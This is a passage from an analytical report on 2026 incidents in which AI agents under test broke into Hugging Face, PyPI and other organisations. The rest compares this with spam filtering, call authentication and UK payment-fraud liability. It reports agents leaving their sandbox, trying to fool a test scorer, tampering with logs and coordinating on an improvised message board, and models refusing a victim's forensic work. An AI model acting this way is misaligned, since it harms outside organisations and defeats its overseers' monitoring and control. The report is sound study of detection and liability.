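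Identification alone would not have made the deployer in Shambaugh's case respond any faster. A complaints procedure would also need a deadline, a way to pause the agent while someone investigates, and a reply to the person who complained. If every complaint paused the agent, a competitor could abuse the procedure by having its own agents file false ones. A safer rule would immediately stop the agent from contacting the person who complained, and leave any wider suspension to a human reviewer. A false complaint would then block the agent from contacting only one person, but someone in Shambaugh's position would still have to wait for the reviewer to deal with a post on the agent's own blog.

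## Who noticed when AI agents broke into other companies in 2026?

Scott Shambaugh could complain because he had read the agent's post about him, but a company can't complain about an agent inside its systems until somebody notices it. In July 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Each company had both developed and deployed its agents, so it had detailed records of what they did, while the organisations they broke into had only the traces on their own machines.

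### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On Saturday 11 July, agents running on two OpenAI models entered its internal systems. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. Independent investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

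Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that a language model sorts the signals from the company's security software, and that a combination of several signals exposed the attack. Staff cut off the agents' network access on Monday 13 July. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC that day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates the first leak from Hugging Face's servers to 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, almost 58 hours before the last recorded action.

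Hugging Face staff could have stepped in sooner. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, writes that the company's system recognised an attack but did not raise the alert's severity or page the on-call team. noze, using the same timeline, says that nothing connected the signals during the attack. Hugging Face's own statement fits Hatagale's version better. The severity stayed too low according to both accounts.

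Rob Lee co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed. He writes on the website of SANS, a security training organisation, that each of the agents' early probes fell below the threshold for escalation. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes, on any day of the week.

The delay mattered because the agents went from running code on one server to having administrator control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face later rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because responders could not tell the test code scattered across it from real malware.

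The agents took less data than this might suggest. Hugging Face's full timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), lists five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test. OpenAI later added that the agents had downloaded four private code repositories. The timeline also covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, but this count starts two days before the agents got into Hugging Face.

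### What OpenAI's staff did with their alerts

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before July. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent accessing the internet without permission and using a message board that agents had improvised inside Artifactory, a store of software packages. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and identified the message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

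On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and took it down. After an alert the next day, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They shut down the compromised installation, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw the agents had used. However, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC.

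OpenAI's timeline lists no further alert until 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended. On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. The 19 July alert concerned unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, and nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face.

The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and its investigation had found OpenAI's server name. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that this is how OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible.

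All three alerts concerned OpenAI's own systems: a scan of its network, a crashed service and misuse of its accounts. The monitoring protected OpenAI reasonably well but raised no alarm about the company the agents were breaking into.

### Why an alert was not enough

OpenAI does not explain the decision of 27 June. A plausible reason is that ExploitGym tests agents on attacking software, so an agent probing a network may have looked like part of the test. People who run such tests see many alarming actions that turn out to be harmless, and similar experience leads approvers to approve requests without checking them carefully. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

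On 5 July, the staff fixed the software but didn't change how the agents behaved. Agents with similar tasks then looked for another flaw and found one. The responders had worked out how the agents got out, but somebody also needed to ask why they kept trying.

Even on 19 July, responders did not begin stopping the runs until more than five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03 UTC. In that time the agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's store and took full control of a server.

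OpenAI now expects staff who receive an urgent alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff should have paused it, because the alert was real. The rule will also interrupt some harmless experiments, and OpenAI does not estimate how many. Lee's post-mortem similarly advises any organisation that runs agents to name a person responsible for them and agree in advance who may shut them down.

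OpenAI also says its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer. They tried to tamper with records of their work, but OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors use. Still, OpenAI judged that its monitoring would have caught the agents after it knew what to look for, and a page would have changed nothing if it had led to the same decision as on 27 June.

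Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that 700 of them took part in the attack. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, as Forlini reports, so they did not assess the decisions of 27 June and 5 July.

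### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July, staff had found six runs in which Claude models had broken into three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. When it published its findings on 30 July, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

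Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and the machines were online.

In one incident, a real company's web address matched the name of the fictional target. Claude took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs that attacked this company, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the system was real and continued the attack. Anyone reading that reasoning at the time could have raised the alarm.

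In another incident, a newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Stopping limited the harm, but Anthropic did not learn of the break-in until its July review, so it could not warn the company before then.

Only about one run in 23,500 involved a break-in. A person who read a random 5% of the records would have had only about a 26% chance of seeing at least one of the six runs with break-ins. Finding cases this rare reliably requires searching every record. Anthropic's search took about a day, and the company accepts that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped expose the problem earlier.

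The remaining incident involved PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Claude uploaded a malicious package, which PyPI's automated defences removed after about an hour without any help from the deployer. By then 15 systems had run the package. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them for malware. Claude collected login details from the company's scanner and used them to get further into its systems.

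### How the detection times compare

| Who could have noticed | When the harm began | When they noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | When Claude published the package | When its defences removed the package | About an hour |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | Less than 58 hours |
| OpenAI | 11 July | 20 July | About nine days |
| Anthropic | April, in the earliest case | 24 July | At least 12 weeks |
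| The two organisations Anthropic reached | April or later | When Anthropic told them | They had not noticed by themselves |

Some of the organisations that AI agents broke into detected it quickly, while others missed it entirely. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team and AI-assisted monitoring, and more than 130 people signed its report on the attack. Anthropic's models got into the other organisations through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, and organisations with those weaknesses probably have little monitoring too.

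The developers had far better records than any recipient, but they left much of the evidence unread. Their delays are therefore better evidence of how little they were looking than of what a deployer can see.

Hugging Face and OpenAI also each had only part of the information. By 5 July, OpenAI knew that its agents had broken into a system they were only supposed to use, but not where they went next. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew about the attack but not whose agents were behind it. Once the two companies compared credentials, they linked the attack to OpenAI's agents within a day. A faster way for victims and developers to exchange such details might have saved several days, although Hugging Face had already ended the intrusion on its own.

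The table includes only break-ins that someone noticed and disclosed, so it can't show how often anyone detects such intrusions. Both sides may well have missed others, since both of the organisations that Anthropic reached had been unaware of the intrusions. OpenAI also found that its agents had entered accounts on four public services and said it would notify the services' owners, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Anthropic has urged other developers to search their own records.

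### How safety filters got in the defender's way

After finding the intrusion, Hugging Face had to work out what thousands of actions had done. It first gave the logs to commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because the logs were full of attack commands and the safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, the same difficulty as in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example. These false alarms hindered the victim's investigation.

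Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. With the model's help, investigators decoded hidden data and recovered four times as many secrets as a plain search of the logs found, according to noze. Hugging Face says AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days. The refusals therefore slowed the investigation but did not stop it, and Hugging Face does not say by how much.

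OpenAI's agents faced no such filters, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Hugging Face does not want providers to abandon filters. It advises defenders to prepare for attacks by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves, and Lee agrees that applying for an exemption is no substitute. But a small charity may have neither the hardware nor the staff to run its own model. Providers could instead verify security teams in advance, much as *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposes for other sensitive uses, though a charity would have to register before it knew it needed help.

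### Would an approval gate have helped?

No person approved each action in these tests, so the tests are evidence about monitoring at the origin, not about approval gates. Both developers had removed protections that their customers normally get. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its standard coding setup cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task by more than 99%, and its automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Both companies are assessing their own products, but their findings give some reason to think a customer's agent is less likely to behave this way.

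Reviewing all 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's timeline at 45 seconds each would have taken 220 hours, or about two people working around the clock for the whole four and a half days. Refusing a single action at the right time might have been enough to stop the break-in, but the reviewer would have had to recognise which action to refuse.

Anthropic's approvers would have had a harder problem, because both Anthropic and Irregular believed the machines were offline. An approver who believed this would have thought Claude was attacking a practice target, as instructed, and would probably have allowed it. A working block on internet traffic would not have depended on anyone's judgement. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security firm NyxLab, says in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) that safety increasingly depends on what authority agents have as well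 as on which actions require approval.

### How much can ordinary security prevent?

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. Good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

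Anthropic's incidents fit this assessment well, since its models found no complex flaws. The Hugging Face incident fits it only partly. The agents discovered new weaknesses in the company's software, but one login mistakenly given administrator rights over several groups of servers let them get much further.

The Centre can judge only the attacks somebody noticed. Good practice also takes work that many recipients already struggle to do, as the backlog of software flaws shows. But many of the attackers the Centre describes use cheap open models or illicitly resold access, so recipients need their own defences no matter how carefully OpenAI and Anthropic supervise their tests.

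Lee recommends planting decoys, such as fake passwords and servers, because agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. Since no legitimate user has a reason to touch a decoy, an alert from one is much less likely to be a false alarm than the faint signals that Hugging Face's system rated too low. A small organisation can plant a fake password cheaply, but it still needs someone on call when an agent tries the password.

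## What does the fight against email spam show?

A small organisation with nobody on call at night already has a spam filter that its mail provider runs around the clock. Email is a useful precedent for agents' outward actions because anyone can write to anyone and sending costs almost nothing.

### Why does nobody approve each email?

People already approve the emails they write by pressing send, and this does nothing to stop spammers. Independent reviewers would have to read strangers' private mail, and there is far too much of it. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. At five seconds each, reading only those emails, and no legitimate ones, would take about 21 million hours, or 3.5 million reviewers with six productive hours a day.

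Mail providers at the receiving end built automatic checks instead. A blocklist is a shared list of internet addresses that have recently sent spam, often to decoy mailboxes that no honest sender would write to. The receiving server looks up the sender's address on the list and can refuse the message without reading it. A content filter compares the text and links with those of earlier spam. Providers also track each sender's behaviour, including how often recipients report its messages as spam. This record, called the sender's reputation, affects how the provider treats the next message.

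Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured how well these defences worked when spammers were sending an estimated 120 billion messages a day. They studied Storm, a botnet, which is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. A few master servers passed instructions through relay machines to the computers that sent the spam. The researchers let Storm infect eight of their own machines, which then served as relays, and altered the instructions passing through them. They replaced the links in the spam so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site, and added their own test mailboxes to the address lists.

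Receiving servers accepted only about 24% of the emails in a campaign for an online pharmacy, partly because of blocklists and invalid addresses. Filters then caught nearly all of the accepted emails. About one in 14,600 of the messages sent to the Gmail test accounts reached the inbox, compared with one in 58,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. Kanich and colleagues warn against ranking the services on one short campaign.

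Spammers adapted to each defence. They responded to blocklists by sending through other people's infected computers, whose addresses had no record of spam. When content filters came into use, they varied the wording of every message and sent even more.

Spam made up 45% of worldwide email traffic in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky (2026). But people see very little of it. Google said in 2023 that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If it blocked 15 billion messages a day, at most about 15 million a day got through. Google did not say how many wanted messages the filters blocked by mistake.

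This protection depends heavily on the size of the email provider. *The Economics of Spam*, a working paper by Reiley and Rao (2012), argues that large providers can filter more cheaply, which helped concentrate email in a few companies. Kanich and colleagues found many smaller mail domains that appeared to have no effective defence.

### What did spammers earn, and what did everyone else lose?

The pharmacy campaign shows how little a spammer needed to earn from each message.

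| Stage | Number | Share of emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent in 26 days | 347.6 million | 100% |
| Emails that receiving servers accepted | About 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the advertised site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88, or just under $8 per million emails. The researchers saw only about 1.5% of Storm's activity, so they estimated that the whole campaign earned around $7,000 a day. They stress that this is a single data point.

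Hiring someone to send spam cost just under $80 per million emails at the time, about ten times what the campaign earned. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's operators were running the pharmacy campaign themselves. They thought margins might be thin enough that new defences could make spamming unprofitable.

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that American firms and consumers lost almost $20 billion a year to spam, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 lost for every dollar of revenue, even without counting losses outside the United States. Hern (2012), in *The economics of spam*, lists harms including time wasted on junk, important messages lost in the spam folder, and the need for servers with more than five times the capacity that email would otherwise require. A provider that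 hides spam from its users still has to pay for the machines that receive and sort it.

Stopping the payments was another way to attack the spam business. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced spam from the link in the message to the sale. It examined almost a billion advertised links and concentrated on medicines, replica goods and software. Three banks handled the payments for 95% of the advertised products, according to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011). One bank in Azerbaijan handled over 60% of the researchers' test purchases, according to their project page at ICIR, an internet research centre.

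A spammer can easily register a new web address, but finding another bank willing to take the payments is harder. The researchers suggested that Visa and Mastercard refuse to settle payments to known spammers' accounts. Discover magazine noted that this would raise civil-liberties concerns. The same approach could work against an agent that sends messages to make money, but it would not have stopped the AI Village emails, which asked for no payment.

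### What senders have to do

A sender's reputation is of little use if anyone can send mail under that sender's name. Mail systems therefore use three linked checks:

- SPF checks whether the domain named as the sender has authorised the server that sent the message, as EmailCloud's *2024* explains.
- DKIM checks a digital signature to confirm that a particular domain signed the message and that nobody has since changed the signed parts.
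- DMARC checks whether a domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line, and lets that domain's owner tell receivers what to do if it doesn't.

Senders have to set these up, and many were slow to do so. In 2022 Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail to Gmail, and users received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages.

Since February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo have had stricter rules for bulk senders. Google applies its rules to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses. These senders must authenticate their mail, let people unsubscribe from commercial messages with one click, and process those requests within two days. They must also keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%. In November 2025, Google began rejecting more of the mail that breaks its rules, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

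Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages after the 2024 rules, a reduction of 265 billion over the year, and that 50% more bulk senders had begun following good security practice. The figures appear in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, published by Valimail, which sells authentication services. They show that senders complied, but not that people received less spam, because a spammer can register a domain and authenticate its mail. Google also requires only a DMARC policy of "none", under which the domain owner doesn't ask receivers to reject anything. Authentication mainly helps by tying each message to a domain, so that a spammer's domain develops a bad reputation.

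These rules require work from senders, but receivers imposed them. Google and Yahoo could do this because few bulk senders can do without access to the two companies' users. A volunteer maintainer or a town records office has no such leverage over the companies that deploy agents.

Some internet providers also stop customers' computers from delivering mail directly to other mail servers by blocking port 25, the channel normally used for this. Storm's software checked for the block by having each newly infected computer try to reach a large mail provider through port 25. If the attempt failed, the computer sent no spam, though the criminals could still use it for other attacks. A limit at the origin can therefore keep an infected computer from sending spam, but this example doesn't show how much spam such limits prevent overall.

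Shutting down the spammers' own operations could have a much larger effect. Worldwide email traffic fell by a third in 2009 after one big spammer was shut down, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012). The Storm botnet was similarly vulnerable because its few master servers were typically at "bullet-proof" hosts, companies that tolerate criminal customers. Cutting off such a host could disable thousands of infected computers that blocklists would otherwise have to find one by one. But removals alone did not solve the problem, as spammers were still sending about 100 billion messages a day in 2012.

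### Why caller authentication helped less

American phone companies use an identity check called STIR/SHAKEN, which is meant to stop callers from faking their numbers. The company that puts a call onto the network signs the call and adds a grade. An A means the company knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't verified their right to use the number, and a C usually means it has no relationship with the caller. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the grade to help decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

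The number of robocalls (automated calls) has changed little. Americans received 52.5 billion in 2025, and the annual total stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for five years, according to the trade site Telecompetitor. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports a somewhat lower total of 48.7 billion for the 12 months to July 2026, though July's figure was the highest for any month in a year. About half of July's calls were telemarketing or suspected scams, but robocalls also include useful calls, such as payment reminders. The totals might have been higher without STIR/SHAKEN, but it clearly hasn't protected phones as well as filters protect inboxes.

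One reason is that the signatures work only on internet-based phone networks, and many calls still pass through older equipment. A record 54.3% of calls arrived with a signature in July 2026, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026), which uses data from the company's customers. TNS (2026), another seller of call-protection services, found that the largest carriers signed 85% of the traffic between them in 2025, while the figure for smaller carriers was 17.5%.

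Phone companies also grade their own customers, and they earn more when those customers make more calls. In TransNexus's data, the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 98.6% of those calls. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from the American telecommunications regulator, cites an estimate that 48% of illegal calls carry an A. It also describes how Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 calls that played a fake recording of President Biden's voice. Lingo had taken the customer's word that the customer had the right to use the numbers.

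The grades are still somewhat informative. In TransNexus's July data, robocalls made up 1.7% of the calls with an A and 8.7% of those with a C. But the FCC acknowledges that authentication often doesn't reveal who is calling. A mail provider can examine a message before delivering it, but a phone company has to decide whether to connect a call before the caller has spoken.

Email authentication, like an agent's signature, can't show that a message is welcome. But the receiving provider also keeps its own record of complaints, which the sender can't write. Recipients of agents' requests would need a similar record. Otherwise, a company that signs requests for thousands of paying customers would have the same financial reason as a phone company to vouch for bad requests.

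The FCC now wants phone companies to investigate the companies whose calls they carry. According to one analysis it cites, 25 carriers account for 80% of illegal calls, so refusing traffic from a few of them could make a large difference. The FCC can also ban a provider from American networks, which is the telephone equivalent of removing a spammer's host. In November 2026 it banned eight providers for ignoring requests to trace illegal calls, and other companies had two days to stop accepting their traffic, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026).

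### Does AI-written spam get past the filters?

Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda found signs of AI use in 51% of spam, according to Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*. Okeke (2025) reports a figure of only 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as someone such as a manager or supplier. Attackers used AI to polish their writing and produce several versions of the same message, according to the researchers' page at Columbia University.

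These figures don't measure how much AI-written spam reaches inboxes, because the dataset consisted of spam that had already been detected (Greenberg, *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated*). Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, did not think the trend was worrying as long as the spam remained text (Shein, 2025, *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*).

*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites an experiment in which detection rates fell substantially after a language model reworded phishing emails. The filters tested included Gmail's and two other widely used products, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that AI-written phishing was worded more like legitimate mail than older phishing was, which may explain the drop. But mail providers can check more than wording. A reworded email may still come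 from a suspicious server or link to a known malicious site.

AI also makes it easier to tailor a message to one person. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested emails that models wrote using the targets' public social media posts. Language models judged 75% to 92% of these emails to be personalised, depending on the model or method, compared with 8.6% of targeted phishing emails from a real-world collection. Because models did the judging, the exact percentages may be inaccurate. The paper attributes the difference mainly to the personal information rather than to fluent writing. An agent can collect such information by itself, much as the one in AI Village found Rob Pike's address.

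AI-written phishing emails can both get past filters and persuade people. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a 2024 study of phishing emails that appeared to come from inside the recipient's own organisation. The AI-written emails were as effective as those written by communications professionals.

These results suggest that an email's text has become a weaker clue to whether it is spam. There is much less evidence that whole filtering systems are failing. But Google's 99.9% figure dates from October 2023, so it is a poor guide to how well Gmail handles today's AI-written mail.

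### How agents differ from spammers

Filters work best against senders who have a bad record or repeat themselves. The agent that wrote to Pike had no bad record and didn't repeat itself. It used an ordinary Google Workspace account, so its mail came from servers with a good reputation. A blocklist that included those servers would also have stopped mail from many innocent people. Authentication gave no reason to refuse the message either.

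The agents sent too little mail for the bulk-sender rules to matter. At least three recipients objected, out of roughly 157 acts of kindness. That is about 2%, more than six times Google's limit for spam reports, but these people complained in replies or in public, and a provider can't learn much from three complaints. Large spam campaigns give filters far more data. Some of Storm's computers were not yet on a major blocklist when they received their orders. Of those that were listed later, half were listed within an hour and a half, but by then they had already sent some of their spam. A blocklist stops later messages only after some early ones have gotten through, which doesn't help when an agent takes only one harmful action.

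Agents can also profit from sending fewer, more careful messages if each success is worth enough. If an agent spends 10 cents on computing for every email, it has to earn almost 13,000 times as much per message as the pharmacy spam did to break even. That would rule out most old-fashioned bulk spam, but not a fraud that takes $5,000 from one in every 10,000 recipients, which would earn an average of 50 cents per message. A deployer who isn't trying to make money, such as Sage, doesn't need to break even.

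Email filters also have the advantage of a spam folder, where they can put messages that might be spam and recipients can retrieve any that aren't. Recipients can create something similar for some other actions by agents, for instance by keeping deleted files for 30 days, but not for a post on someone else's website.

Some duties of bulk email senders would suit agents well. A one-click opt-out, for example, would let a recipient stop all of a deployer's agents from writing again. This would work best with honest deployers, who are also the most likely to have an agent that annoys people by mistake. Volume limits are easier to avoid. If a deployer ran 1,000 agents from separate personal accounts and each sent five emails a day, they would send 5,000 a day in total without any single account looking like a bulk sender.

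## What does payment fraud show about dividing losses?

In some countries, the companies that handle a payment must cover some or all of a fraud victim's loss, whereas nobody repays the people and companies that lose time and money to spam. The rules on payment fraud differ on who pays and when, so comparing them provides some evidence on whether companies prevent more harm when they have to pay for it.

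### Who can prevent a loss most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should keep down the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make the least-cost avoider pay, meaning the party that could have prevented the loss most cheaply. That party then has a reason to compare the price of each precaution with the harm it would prevent, so a court only needs to identify who is best placed to choose a precaution and doesn't have to work out which one is best.

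Often both sides can help reduce losses. Suppose a type of agent action causes the recipient an average loss of 1,000. The deployer can run a check that costs 200 and cuts the average loss to 400. The recipient can run one that costs 100 and cuts it to 500. If both check, the average loss falls to 200. The total cost per action is 600 if either side checks alone (200 + 400 for the deployer, 100 + 500 for the recipient) and 500 if both do (300 + 200). The two sides therefore tie as least-cost avoider, and relying on either one alone costs 100 more than having both check.

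Each side will check only if doing so lowers its own costs, which depends on the liability rule.

| Liability rule | Does the deployer check? | Does the recipient check? | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient bears every loss | No | Yes | 600 |
| The deployer bears every loss | Yes | No | 600 |
| Each bears half | No | Yes | 600 |
| The deployer pays only if it skipped its check | Yes | Yes | 500 |
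| The deployer pays unless the recipient skipped its check | Yes | Yes | 500 |

A deployer that never pays for losses saves nothing by checking, and neither does a recipient who is always fully compensated. An equal split doesn't lead both to check either. Once the recipient checks, the deployer's check would reduce the expected loss by another 300, but the deployer would save only half of that, 150. The check costs it 200, so it doesn't check. No other split works, because the deployer has to bear more than two-thirds of the loss before its check is worthwhile, and the recipient more than half, which adds up to more than the whole loss.

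In *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973), John Prather Brown proposed a solution, which is to make liability depend on whether someone took a required precaution. If the deployer pays only when it skipped its check, it will check, because otherwise it would owe at least 500. The recipient then bears the remaining loss, and spends 100 to cut it from 400 to 200. The rule in the last row instead requires the recipient to take a precaution. The recipient spends 100 to keep its right to compensation, and the deployer spends 200 to cut its expected bill from 500 to 200.

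These two rules differ in who bears the 200 of loss that remains when everyone has been careful. Steven Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, pointed out that this affects how often people take the risk. Suppose each action is worth 350 to the deployer but costs 500 in total, so it does more harm than good. A deployer that is liable only for skipping its check spends 200 on the check and goes ahead. If it also had to pay for the remaining loss, it would face costs of 400 and hold back. But recipients who expect compensation have less reason to limit their own exposure, for instance by keeping valuable data out of agents' reach. Shavell showed that no liability rule gives both sides the right incentives for how often to take the risk.

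Brown's solution also requires someone to establish afterwards whether each side took proper care. A log can show that an approver clicked "allow", but not whether they read the request.

### What changes with a thousand recipients?

Suppose the same agent acts on 1,000 recipients, each facing an expected loss of 1,000. If a person approves every action at 200 per action, all the costs grow a thousandfold and the comparison stays the same. A fixed rule in software, such as a block on emails to anyone who isn't already a customer, costs about the same however many actions it covers. Assume, as in the table, that such a rule costs 200 in total and works as well as the human approver.

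| Who checks | Cost of checking | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients only | 100,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Human approver only | 200,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Human approver and recipients | 300,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Fixed rule only | 200 | 400,000 | 400,200 |
| Fixed rule and recipients | 100,200 | 200,000 | 300,200 |

The deployer is now clearly the least-cost avoider, but only because of the fixed rule. The rule doesn't have to work as well as a person. If it prevented only 40% of the loss instead of 60%, the total cost would still be about the same as with human approval. The rule also makes an equal split of losses more effective. Even when every recipient checks, the rule cuts the remaining losses by 300,000, so a deployer that bears half of them saves 150,000 by spending 200.

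Recipients can benefit from scale in the same way when an intermediary runs one filter for all of them, as mail providers do. The advantage also shifts to the recipient when 1,000 deployers each send one request to the same town office, because one filter at the office could replace 1,000 separate rules. A check is often cheapest where one piece of software can cover the most actions, provided that it can recognise the harmful ones.

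### How does Britain split the loss from scams?

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money from their own account. The victim may think they are buying a car or investing their savings. The bank's identity checks don't catch the fraud because the account holder did authorise the payment. British consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023.

At that time most large banks followed a voluntary code on refunds. Its members reimbursed 68% of the money their customers lost in 2023, while most other firms reimbursed 17%. On 7 October 2024 refunds became compulsory for payments between British accounts over Faster Payments, the country's main system for instant transfers, and CHAPS, which handles large ones. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) sets out the rules, which apply to banks and other payment firms and cover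 individuals, very small businesses and charities.

The victim's bank, called the sending bank, decides whether a claim qualifies and normally has five business days to settle it. It may deduct an excess of up to £100 from the refund. It can then recover half of the refund from the receiving bank, where the money went. If a customer loses £10,000, the sending bank can refund £9,900 and collect £4,950 from the receiving bank. If it refunds the full £10,000, it still collects only £4,950 and bears the extra £100 itself.

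Banks have to refund at most £85,000 per claim, and they can refuse to refund a customer who took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent. The bank has to prove gross negligence, which means "a significant degree of carelessness", such as ignoring a specific warning that a payment is probably a scam. Banks can't apply the gross negligence exception or the excess to customers whose vulnerability left them less able to protect themselves. The scheme excludes international payments, transfers to a customer's own account at a cryptocurrency exchange, and ordinary disputes with a genuine seller.

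### Which bank is nearer the origin?

In a payment scam, the fraudster sends a message to the victim, and the victim then sends money to the fraudster. The sending bank serves the victim, so it resembles a mail provider that filters its customers' incoming mail. The receiving bank holds the fraudster's account and is nearer the origin of the harm. The banks' names can therefore mislead anyone who compares them with the sender and recipient of an email. The fraudster corresponds to a malicious deployer, and both banks are intermediaries.

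The comparison changes if a fraudster tricks a company's agent into paying a false invoice. The company, as the agent's deployer, is then the victim, and the sending bank works for the company.

APP fraud also has an approval gate, and the victim is the approver. The customer sees the amount, the payee and often a warning, and still approves the payment. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), banks now have specialist staff who talk to customers in high-risk cases and try to make them reconsider, which the banks call "breaking the spell".

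The 2024 rule made the biggest difference to receiving banks, which had generally paid nothing when their customers turned out to be fraudsters. The regulator thought these banks needed a financial reason to look harder for fraud because they "provide the accounts that fraudsters control and use". A similar rule for agents would charge part of the loss to whichever company gave a harmful agent its account, even though that company didn't harm the victim directly.

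### Did fraud fall?

The regulator commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate the first year. Frontier collected data from 23 payment firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments. It found that the value of APP scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million that people sent. Victims recovered 65% of what they lost, up from 54%. The regulator reports 88%, but that figure leaves out claims that banks judged ineligible.

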